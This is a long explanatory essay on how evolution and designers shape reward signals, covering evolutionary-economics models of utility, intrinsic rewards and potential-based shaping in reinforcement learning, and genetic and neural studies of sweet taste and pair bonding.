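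Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with two situations in which accepting is equally valuable on average, but the agent has better information in one. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 where the information is better and 3/8 where it is worse. Evolution can produce the difference by adding a penalty of 1/4 for leaving food in plain sight. Someone with this penalty would be happiest if the cashews were out of sight, and least happy looking at them without eating any. But they also construct a case in which the agent needs a push only where its information is better.

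### Why a taste evolves more easily than knowledge

Selection can adjust an animal's tastes even if nothing in the animal represents the reason for them. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of carrots, which contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, and those who eat more carrots have more surviving young, the stronger liking will spread, however many causal steps lie between eating carrots and having more surviving young.

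To eat carrots because it understood this chain, an animal would need a built-in representation of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects change reproduction. Knowing only one of these facts would help little, so evolution would have to find the whole arrangement by trial and error among a vastly larger number of possibilities. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people seem to be born with some knowledge of grammar, but a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of even current nutritional knowledge would take thousands.

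A taste can also improve in small steps. In the model, if an indifferent agent would do better to accept, each small increase in its liking for the act raises its fitness, until the liking reaches its best strength. Selection needs only mutations that make an animal like something a little more or a little less.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, preliminary draft) gives a possible human example. Mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. A person can act on the smell without knowing that immune systems exist or that compatibility affects the health of children.

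### Adding tastes to a desire for offspring

Like Singh and colleagues, Rayo and Robson separate lasting facts, such as the value of fatty food, from local ones, such as where the prey is today. They prove that, under certain conditions, a utility function with two parts leads to the best choice given both kinds of facts. One part is the individual's offspring, and the other depends on the act itself. If an individual would stop eating fat too soon because they don't know its lasting value, the second part makes the next mouthful more attractive by exactly the amount they overlook. The conditions are fairly restrictive. For example, different actions must not undermine each other, and a better state of the world must make every action more productive. When the conditions hold, tastes can eliminate the loss from ignorance, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's example they removed less than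 half of it.

In both models, the agent still gets utility from reproducing, so they explain why evolution would add a taste for food to a desire for descendants, but not why an animal might lack the desire for descendants. The sampling argument comes closer to explaining this, because births are so few and so late that rewarding them adds little to what an animal can learn. It also applies to animals that cannot reason about their descendants.

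Robson and Robalino combine the two lines of argument in a metaphor where evolution owns a firm and the individual manages it. The manager knows the local conditions, so the owner leaves daily decisions to them and influences those decisions through a contract, which represents the utility function. A person may not learn the benefits of a varied diet from their own experience, for example, but a utility function can reflect the experience of many generations. Unlike the contract in the metaphor, the utility function is not designed by anyone.

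Economists often treat utility as just a convenient description of people's choices. According to Robson and Robalino, Robson and Samuelson argued in 2024 that utility is a measurable level of brain activity that causes those choices. More tentatively, they suggested that this activity may be pleasure. On that view, the economic models describe the evolution of something close to a reward signal. Cambridge University Press announced Robson and Samuelson's book on the subject, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, for the end of September 2026.

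### Rewarding fitness directly in a simulation

A programmer who controls a whole simulated world can avoid some of the difficulties that an animal would face, because the computer has a record of which agents are alive and how they are related. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, João Abrantes and two colleagues used this information to write a reward function that pays agents for copies of their genes. At each step, agent i receives

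r = Σ k(i, j)

where the sum runs over every living agent j, including i itself, and k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. An agent that shares half its genes with each of two others, and none with anyone else, receives 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted total of the same sum over all later steps.

To calculate this reward for itself, an animal would have to compare its genes at every moment with those of every living member of its species, including those it had never met. It would also have to know how many copies of its genes would exist after its death. Abrantes and colleagues accept that the reward has to come from outside the agent and is "only possible within a simulation".

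The final reward, which an agent receives when it dies, is hard to calculate even in a simulation. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the simulation would have to run for 88 steps after the death to calculate the reward to within 0.1. Abrantes and colleagues instead estimated it by averaging the surviving agents' value estimates, giving close relatives more weight, so the dying agent's last reward is a prediction of how well its family will do.

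In Abrantes and colleagues' first simulated world, five families of agents lived on a grid, where they gathered food, attacked each other and gave birth to exact copies of themselves. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Next they learned to gather enough food to reproduce, which brought more relatives into contact, and violence within families peaked. It fell once agents began to recognise and spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on part of their stored food. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, that family shrank, so the sacrifices were helping its genes to spread.

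They also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that varies an agent's policy at random and keeps the changes that score well over a whole run. Agents trained on the kinship reward formed larger populations and lived longer. When the best families from both methods shared a world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. But CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds where agents adapt to each other. The experiment also didn't include agents with evolved tastes, so it can't show whether a fitness-based reward would beat evolved tastes.

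Delay was a problem even in this simple world. A family that gathers food badly takes time to starve, so the kinship reward falls only well after the mistakes that caused the decline. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues gave some agents a reward they called "sugary", based on the food that an agent and its relatives collected. The sequence of behaviour from attacking everyone to self-sacrifice comes from those agents. Families trained with the original kinship reward went through the same stages, but they learned more slowly and progressed less evenly. Abrantes and colleagues still consider the kinship reward more correct, because it measures exactly what they want to maximise.

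## How a reward makes up for a learner's limits

Abrantes and colleagues rewarded their agents for copies of their genes, following the usual practice in reinforcement learning of rewarding an agent for whatever its designer wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, point out that this practice assumes the agent should learn from the same measure its designer uses to judge it, an assumption researchers seldom examine. They argue that the two need not be the same, and that an agent with limits should often receive a reward that differs from the designer's objective in a way that depends on those limits.

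### Separating the objective from the reward

Using the objective as the reward is simpler because the designer has one less thing to choose. Sorg and colleagues compare six kinds of agent to work out what a separate reward could add. They judge all six by the designer's objective. The agents differ in their reward and in their other settings, such as the learning rate or how many steps they plan ahead.

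| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is the objective | Conventional agent | Best conventional agent | Unlimited agent, objective as reward |
| Best available reward | Conventional settings, better reward | Best limited agent | Unlimited agent, best reward |

Performance can't fall from left to right or from top to bottom, because each move only gives the designer more options. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments the best limited agent does strictly better than the best conventional agent. They also conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward, since it can already do as well as possible on the objective itself. (The printed text names a different pair of agents at this point, but the reasoning applies to the two in the right-hand column.)

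Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so in their experiments Sorg and colleagues compare the two agents in the left-hand column, which have the same settings but different rewards.

### A worm the agent cannot see

A foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how large the gain can be. The best reward in the experiment favoured actions the agent had not taken recently. The agent is a simulated bird on a 3-by-3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change corridors only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The bird always knows where it is and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when they are on the same square.

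The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation and treats these counts as probabilities. At every step, it calculates the best plan from these probabilities, looking as far ahead as it needs to. But it treats what it observes now as all there is to know, so it can't remember that it has just found a particular corridor empty.

Singh and colleagues counted the worms it ate in a life of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 environments:

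| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. Suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor, having stepped onto that square once. From its counts, it now estimates a probability of 1 that stepping there leads to a worm. The next worm is in another corridor, but the bird steps back and tries the same square again. It finds nothing, and its estimate falls to 1/2, then to 1/3 after another failure. The estimate never reaches zero, and since the bird has never found food anywhere else, even a tiny chance of food there looks better than any alternative. Meanwhile, no worm can appear in the top corridor until the bird eats the one elsewhere. Singh and colleagues describe the bird's model as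 hallucinating food in places where the bird has found it before. A bird that moves at random isn't drawn back to one square, so it eventually finds the next worm.

The best reward function they found was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird is satiated, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. An action that it repeats immediately earns no bonus. If it waits ten steps, it earns 90 per cent of the full bonus, and after a hundred steps 99 per cent. The bird therefore searches the corridors systematically. In most applications of reinforcement learning, exploration is a phase that the agent should leave behind, but here the worm keeps moving and the bird has to keep searching all its life. The bonus suits this task because it builds up again whenever the bird leaves an action alone. The smaller reward for eating is still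 necessary, since without it the bird would eat a worm only as one more action it hadn't tried for a while.

The new reward outweighs the error in the bird's model without correcting it, so the model still predicts food in the wrong places. Sorg and colleagues ran a version of this experiment that included an agent that could track which corridors it had already checked. That agent did better than the forgetful bird did with the best reward for it, so the reward makes up for only part of the missing memory.

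### Different limits, different rewards

An agent that misunderstands its world differently may need a reward with nearly the opposite effect. In another of Sorg and colleagues' grids, two neighbouring squares in the middle form a dark room, and the agent can't tell which one it is on. When rewarded only for worms, it repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward function penalises the agent for being where its model makes large errors. It also includes a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, because otherwise the agent would have little reason to build a model at all.

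With this reward, the agent took the long way round the dark room. Over 200,000 steps it averaged about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, versus 14 for the agent rewarded only for worms. Its average was very close to the best that an agent avoiding the room could do. The forgetful bird had to keep returning to places where its predictions failed, but this agent had to stay away from them, so "reward curiosity" would be poor general advice.

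The reward that Sorg and colleagues found for the dark room also worked in a grid where a giant fan blew the agent away from the food. With that reward, the agent got 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 with the reward they had tuned to that grid and 34 with the objective alone. They call this a small and preliminary illustration. The two grids have much in common, including an obstacle that the agent does better by walking around.

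### How far ahead the agent plans

In the foraging grid, Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the bird could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. This time the bird could see the worm wherever it was, and it never needed to look more than 8 steps ahead. If the worm was beyond the bird's planning horizon, every plan appeared to be worth zero and the bird chose at random. The bonus for actions not tried recently gave those plans different values, so the bird explored systematically until the worm came within range.

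Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth. At depth 0, the reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan never uses its reward to choose an action. At depths of 8 and 9, the bird rewarded only for eating already behaved optimally, so no other reward could improve on it. The best reward helped at the depths in between, where a bird using it sometimes did at least as well as a bird that was rewarded only for eating but planned two steps further. They expect the same pattern with other kinds of limits, with the largest benefit at some intermediate level.

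This result fits the conjecture about unlimited agents, and the researchers conclude that separate rewards have less to offer as agents improve. But they chose a new reward for each depth, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent improves but keeps its old reward, which can do harm.

It also leaves open whether a designer would do better to improve the agent's other settings. Sorg and colleagues studied this in Acrobot, a standard problem in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The objective was to take as few steps as possible over 50 attempts. The agent estimated values by dividing the possible positions and speeds into bins, and the researchers varied the number of bins. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped with every number of bins except the smallest, and from many starting points it helped more than changing the number of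 bins did. Acrobot is a fairer test than the grids because Sorg and colleagues did not construct it themselves.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a bonus to the objective is risky because the agent may learn to pursue the bonus instead. Suppose a designer pays a robot 1 point for each step towards a door and nothing for a step away from it. The robot can then earn points forever by stepping forwards and backwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

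F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential might be higher closer to the door, for example. The method is called potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

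Suppose γ is 0.9 and two neighbouring squares have potentials of 1 and 2, with the second closer to the door. The robot gets 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for stepping forwards and 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 for stepping back. With the second step discounted, the round trip is worth 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19. If the robot stands still on the first square for two steps, it gets −0.1 each time, which also comes to −0.19 after discounting, so it no longer gains anything by going back and forth.

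Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The same is true of any other change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

This guarantee makes potential-based shaping too weak to help the forgetful bird. The shaping terms cancel along any sequence of states, including those the bird only imagines when it plans. Since it plans without a limit, it would choose the same actions with the bonus as without it, and would keep returning to the same empty corridor. It needs a reward that changes which policy its mistaken calculations rank highest. Singh and colleagues point out more generally that preserving the optimal policy is of little use to an agent that can't reach it.

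They also object that the effect of shaping doesn't last. They cite Wiewiora's result that adding a shaping bonus is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. In their boxes experiment, food appeared only halfway through the learner's life, so a shaping bonus for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted until then.

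Shaping can still help some limited agents. If an agent plans only d steps ahead, its calculation stops before the last term, γᵈΦ(s_d), disappears, so that term affects its choice. A potential that rises towards the worm would therefore guide the bird that can see the worm but can't plan far enough to reach it. But the designer would have to know which states are good, which isn't necessary with the bonus for neglected actions.

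### A signal with a limited range

The simulated agents could receive a reward of any size and notice any difference between two rewards, but a brain probably can't. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as an imperfect instrument for comparing actions and ask how best to use it. Their 2005 draft explains the model with a hunter-gatherer who chooses how to look for fruit. The amount of fruit depends on the choice and on luck. Happiness depends on the amount of fruit, and the gatherer prefers the choice with the highest expected happiness.

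Happiness must lie between a lowest and a highest level, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1, and the gatherer can't rank two choices whose expected happiness is almost the same. Either limit alone would be harmless. If the gatherer could detect any difference in happiness, a tiny one would be enough to identify the better choice, and if happiness had no bounds, evolution could make it rise so steeply that every difference was easy to notice. With both limits, evolution has to use the available range where it is most useful.

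As an example with invented numbers, suppose the best route yields 10 kilograms of fruit on average and a slightly worse one 9.8. Harvests on each route are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and the gatherer can't distinguish expected happiness levels less than 0.05 apart. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilograms, the routes give expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.49, which the gatherer can't tell apart. Now suppose happiness is 1 for any harvest of at least 10 kilograms and 0 for anything less. The better route then gives an expected happiness of 0.50 and the worse one 0.42, so the gatherer can tell them apart. A threshold of 8 kilograms wouldn't work, because harvests on both routes would nearly always exceed it.

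Rayo and Becker proved that the best function in their model always has this all-or-nothing form. As the gatherer's discrimination improves, the best threshold approaches the harvest it can expect from the best choice. They compare the arrangement to the pupil of an eye, which adjusts to the surrounding light so that the eye can detect differences in brightness. Real pleasure comes in degrees. The model produces a jump partly because it attaches no penalty to pleasure or displeasure. If extreme levels carry a penalty, the best function becomes a smooth S-shaped curve that is steepest around the reference point.

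The threshold has to move when conditions change. If a good season adds 3 kilograms to both harvests, a gatherer with the old threshold is happy more than 99 per cent of the time on either route and can't tell which is better. Rayo and Becker derive habituation from this need for a moving threshold. When each season's conditions carry over to the next, apart from random changes, the best forecast of this season's harvest is last season's harvest, so a person should be pleased only when they do at least as well as last time.

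Comparison with other people follows from the same reasoning. If everyone in the group has the same weather, the average harvest shows how much of a person's result was due to the weather, and the best threshold is that average. When both effects operate, the threshold becomes

own last harvest + (others' average now − others' average last time)

A person is then happy if their harvest has grown by at least as much as other people's. So a neighbour's sudden wealth hurts at first but stops hurting if it lasts, even if the person's own income never changes.

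### Expected and experienced pleasure

Someone who knew that success today would raise tomorrow's threshold might hold back today. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not take this effect into account, and cite psychological findings that people underestimate how much they will adapt.

In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that selection could favour this mistake. They distinguish *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the satisfaction that follows it. In their model, a person makes two choices in a row, such as whether to move to California and then how much to surf. The result of the first choice affects the person's final fitness and indicates what to expect from the second. As in Rayo and Becker's model, pleasure is bounded and people can't detect very small differences in it.

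Once the result of the first choice is known, the threshold for the second adjusts to match it. If the person then chooses well, their chance of ending up happy is one half however the first period went, because it depends only on luck in the second. A person who foresaw this, and cared only about how happy they would end up, would see no point in making a good first choice. People make the best first choice if they judge it by a threshold that ignores the later adjustment.

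People in this model are therefore wrong about their future happiness in a predictable way. Those who expect to be very happy or miserable turn out, on average, to be less so. The California example comes from Schkade and Kahneman, who found that people thinking of moving there expected to be much happier, although people who lived there were no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson built their model to explain findings like this one, so the finding isn't an independent test of the model. The model adds the idea that the mistaken forecast can lead to better choices than an accurate one would.

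### Comparison and habituation as aids to learning

The economists' models assume that people know what their choices are likely to yield and have trouble only with comparing the results. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation and comparison would also help an agent that still has to learn what its actions lead to. They gave Q-learning agents a reward with three parts:

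f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, and Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it just took, so r − Q is small or negative when the agent expected a lot. The designer sets the aspiration level ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part contributes.

The agents lived on a 7-by-7 grid with food worth 1 point per step, poison that cost 1 point, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level for each type of reward in each version of this world. The table gives the average objective reward that the agents collected over a lifetime:

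| World | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each visit to the food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison encourages exploration in the same way as the small penalty for hunger in the boxes experiment. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square yields −0.9, so squares the agent has visited soon look worse than untried ones. An agent that learns only from the objective gets zero on every empty square and has to wander at random until it finds the food.

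A fixed aspiration level is a special case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the same potential, ρ/(1 − γ), the formula for F gives a bonus of exactly −ρ at every step. In a task without an end, comparison therefore leaves the best policy unchanged and affects only how the agent learns it. By Wiewiora's result, comparison should also be equivalent to giving the agent high initial estimates. Dubey and colleagues tested comparison against such estimates and report that it can't be reduced to them, which is surprising if the aspiration level is fixed. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the matching initial estimate would be 90, so the outcome of such a test may depend on how high the initial estimates were.

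Comparison also helped when the food moved, although Singh and colleagues expected shaping to help little in changing environments. A likely reason is that experience overwrites only the estimates for actions the agent takes. Rarely visited places therefore stay attractive, and the agent can turn to them when the food disappears.

Habituation, by contrast, makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards. Once the estimates settle, subtracting Q from the reward works like replacing the discount factor γ with γ/(1 + w₂). Habituation also keeps the agent's estimates low. In a small four-square world, the estimate for the food square would eventually reach 100 for an agent with the objective alone, 5 for one with comparison and about 1 for one with both comparison and habituation. When the food moved, the agent with the highest estimate stayed at the empty square longest because its estimate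 took the longest to fall.

These rewards work only if the designer sets the aspiration level well. On a larger 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to find, the agent with comparison alone sometimes learned to put off eating, because reaching the food sent it elsewhere, often to squares where it had had many disappointing results. In a simpler version that always returned the agent to its starting area, one agent took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding habituation prevented this, because a neutral result is better than expected for an agent that has come to expect a bad one. The average reward on the larger grid rose from 103 to 130.

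Dubey and colleagues also tested agents that repeatedly chose among ten levers with uncertain payoffs. When the levers' average payoffs were well spread out, comparing payoffs with a fixed aspiration level raised the agents' total payoff from 4,384 to 4,649, and using an aspiration level that rose over time raised it to 4,796. When all ten levers were nearly equally good, comparison brought no benefit, and the agents received lower rewards for the same performance. If an agent's happiness is the reward it receives, as Dubey and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, these agents were unhappy for no purpose. They acknowledge that this view of happiness is very simple, and that results from small artificial worlds may not carry over to real ones.

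They suggest that habituation and comparison could have evolved for these learning advantages regardless of an agent's constraints. But their agents are constrained, since they explore largely at random and don't track how uncertain their estimates are. An algorithm called UCB, which tracks this uncertainty and favours levers it knows little about, collected 4,876 from the well-spread levers without any aspiration level. It lost its lead when the payoffs changed, which standard UCB is not designed to handle. After the researchers shuffled the payoffs halfway through, the agents with an aspiration level did better than UCB, and when the payoffs drifted at every step, the agent with a rising aspiration level collected the most.

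## How genes build reward signals

A programmer can make anything in a simulated world rewarding by writing a line of code. An animal's reward function has to develop from its genes, which contain no record of what that particular animal will see or learn. This limits which reward functions natural selection can choose from, and a reward for having descendants may not be among them.

### What genes can make rewarding

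Genes can easily make a taste rewarding. One gene encodes a receptor protein that binds sugar, and others guide nerves from the tongue to particular parts of the brain. Sugar then activates the same pathway in every member of the species, so the connection from that pathway to reward can be in place at birth.

No sense organ detects descendants. People form the concept of a grandchild over years of experience, and the brain cells that represent it may lie in different places in different people. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that genes therefore can't connect such concepts directly to reward or fear. He argues, for example, that to make people afraid of death itself, the genome would have to specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, but the circuit would have no fixed location to connect to.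 Turner compares this to finding a particular concept in a trained neural network, which is difficult even for researchers who can inspect every connection.

The argument is weaker for concepts that form in a predictable part of the brain. Most people, for example, have an area that responds to faces in roughly the same location. Genes can also make a learned concept rewarding indirectly. A newly hatched chick tends to follow the first large moving object it sees, which is normally its mother, and soon learns to recognise her. An inborn response to a simple cue therefore produces an attachment to one individual. An infant's cry could work in a similar way for a parent, but great-grandchildren who don't exist yet provide no cue.

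### An innate part and a learning part

Even a good sensor doesn't always make it obvious what to reward. Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) describes a bird that must learn its song and has an inborn circuit that measures how good the song sounds. If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings badly gets little reward for practising, although it needs practice the most. Rewarding worse singing would teach the bird to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves slowly would give up. A desire to be able to sing well would solve the problem, but most birds probably can't form that thought, and genes would have no way to connect it to reward.

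Byrnes answers that different parts of the brain can learn from different signals. The part that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. He cites research by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that real birds work this way. If he is right, the single reward number in the simulations is a simplification.

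Some parts of the brain should not learn from reward. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the shock changed every connection that had contributed to it, the camper might usefully become less keen on camping there. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes therefore holds that basic perception learns by prediction, not directly from reward.

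Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the source of the reward signal. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old, calculate reward and do almost no learning, while other areas, including much of the cortex, learn from the result. If the hypothalamus and brainstem learned to maximise their own signal, they could raise it regardless of what the animal did. The division would also explain why knowledge often fails to change a feeling. For example, Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge is safe, but he is still too frightened to cross it.

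This account is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree even about its starting point, that the brain learns by reinforcement. Some object that the term suggests rewards come from outside the animal, though the redrawn diagram by Singh and colleagues already corrects this. Others doubt that animals maximise a discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes replies that he uses the term broadly, for any learning in which the consequences of an action make it more or less likely. But that definition includes learning that doesn't need a brain. Horridge showed that cockroaches and locusts can learn from the consequences of their movements after losing their heads. In later experiments of this kind, a leg learned to stay bent when straightening it brought a shock. Animals can evidently learn from an inborn signal without a brain, so the existence of such learning isn't by itself evidence for a particular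 division of labour within the brain.

The division is also less sharp than the summary suggests. Synapses in the hypothalamus change with experience, for example during fasting, so the hypothalamus doesn't learn only if such changes count as adjusting a setting. Byrnes himself says that other areas, such as the amygdala, help to calculate rewards and also learn from their own training signals. This learning would let rewards come to depend on things that genes can't specify.

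### A taste lost and a taste regained

For a few rewards, biologists know both the genetic change and the change in preference that goes with it. The clearest cases involve taste. Most mammals like sugar, but cats can't tell sugar water from plain water in a choice test, according to *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a review of cat nutrition. In recordings, their taste nerves respond to salt, sour and bitter substances and to amino acids, but not to sugar.

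*Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this indifference to one gene. Mammals detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. In cats, the gene for T1R3 looks normal, but the gene for T1R2 has lost 247 base pairs. Cells read genes in groups of three bases, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so a cell would misread everything after the deletion until it reached a premature stop signal. The result would be a fragment of 355 amino acids, the last 40 of them from the misread section.

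Li and colleagues found no sign that cats make even this fragment. They searched taste tissue for the gene's RNA with more than 70 primers and for the protein with an antibody that did label taste buds in rats. They also found the same deletion in six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah.

The mutation explains why sugar gives cats no sweet signal, but not what happened to the rest of the pathway. A cat's brain might still produce a reward signal if something else activated the nerves that once carried sweetness. It's also unclear whether cats' ancestors lost the receptor before or after they stopped eating plants. *A Matter of Taste*, a review of taste loss in vertebrates, reports that several lineages of meat-eaters lost the T1R2 gene independently and suggests that specialised diets were the likely cause. In an animal that never eats fruit, mutations that damage the gene do little harm, so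 selection doesn't remove them. But ferrets and Canadian otters also eat meat and still have an intact gene, so diet can't be the only factor.

Hummingbirds changed in the opposite direction. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) reports that the T1R2 gene was missing from the genomes of all ten bird species examined, although alligators have it. Yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water.

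To find out how hummingbirds taste sugar, Baldwin and colleagues put taste receptors from hummingbirds, chickens and chimney swifts into cultured cells and measured the cells' responses. Swifts are the closest living relatives of hummingbirds and eat insects. The difference was in the savoury taste receptor, which consists of T1R1 and T1R3. The chicken and swift versions responded to amino acids but not to sugars. The hummingbird version responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose, and only weakly to some amino acids.

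Baldwin and colleagues then replaced the region of hummingbird T1R3 that binds to food molecules with the chicken's version, and the receptor responded to amino acids instead of sugar. Changing 19 amino acids in that region back to the hummingbird's version restored the response to sugar, but changing only some of the 19 did not. T1R1 must have changed too, since hummingbird T1R3 paired with chicken T1R1 preferred amino acids. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dates the change by reconstructing ancestral receptors. The receptor of the last common ancestor of all hummingbirds, at least 22 million years ago, already responded strongly to sugar, but that of the last common ancestor of hummingbirds and swifts did not.

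The birds mostly preferred solutions that activated the receptor. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drank as much erythritol solution as sucrose solution, although erythritol, which activates the receptor, has no nutritional value. They drank much less of a solution of aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but doesn't activate the hummingbird receptor. They stopped drinking plain water after three or four licks, in about a quarter of a second, which is too fast for digestion to have any effect. Wild Anna's hummingbirds in California showed similar preferences. However, the birds rejected sucralose even when it was mixed with sucrose, although it activated the receptor in cultured cells, so other taste receptors probably affect the decision.

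The hummingbirds' ancestors ate insects and presumably already found savoury food rewarding. If so, a change in the receptor was enough to make nectar rewarding, without new connections in the brain. Baldwin and colleagues tested the receptor and the birds' drinking but not the pathway between them, so this is an inference. The receptor change would explain how a new primary reward can evolve without genes that specify anything about flowers.

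### Sugar in the gut

Animals detect sugar in the gut as well as on the tongue. Holman's rats came to prefer a flavour that he had paired with food delivered straight to the stomach, and a more recent mouse study, *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti et al., 2020), identifies much of the pathway by which this kind of learning could work. The researchers gave mice a choice between a glucose solution and an artificial sweetener, at concentrations they found equally attractive at first. Within 48 hours, the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without a working sweet receptor made the same switch, although they couldn't taste the difference.

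Tan and colleagues traced the signal from the gut to the brain. Glucose in the intestine activated sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem, and these activated a group of neurons in the brainstem. Artificial sweetener had almost no effect on either. Cutting the vagus nerve stopped the brainstem neurons from responding. When the researchers silenced the brainstem neurons with a toxin, mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to water, but no longer came to prefer glucose to sweetener. The taste of sugar and its effect in the gut therefore contribute separately to how much a mouse drinks. Activating this circuit artificially could also make mice prefer something they had not preferred before.

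The gut sensor is closer than the tongue to the outcome of being fed, but it doesn't measure energy either. Mice developed a strong preference for a modified form of glucose that their bodies can't use as fuel, but not for fructose, which does supply energy. The difference appears to depend on SGLT1, a protein that carries both glucose and the modified form, but not fructose, across the wall of the intestine. A drug that blocks SGLT1 greatly reduced the vagus nerve's response to glucose. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* later reported that mice lacking the SGLT1 gene had no vagal response to sugar, while their response to fat was unaffected.

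The review *Learning of food preferences*, however, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer a flavour paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm or removed its sensory connections there. These older studies measured preference for a flavour, whereas Tan and colleagues measured a choice between two bottles, so the results may not conflict directly. Or glucose may reach the brain's reward circuits by more than one route.

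### Attachment to a particular mate

Unlike sugar, which is the same substance for every animal, a mate is an individual that an animal has to learn to recognise. Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs, but a vole's genes can't specify which other vole it will meet. The vole therefore has to learn during its life to find that particular partner rewarding.

For a long time, the leading explanation involved oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward-related brain areas than montane voles, a related species that doesn't form pairs. In montane voles, the receptors are more concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. This suggested that mating releases oxytocin in both species, but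 makes the partner rewarding only in prairie voles, because they have more receptors in reward-related areas.

Experiments seemed to confirm it. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, another review, describes how female prairie voles preferred a partner to a strange male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains. A drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the reward areas, were friendlier to their partners and cared more for unfamiliar pups. In males, blocking a receptor for the related hormone vasopressin before mating could prevent them from preferring their partner.

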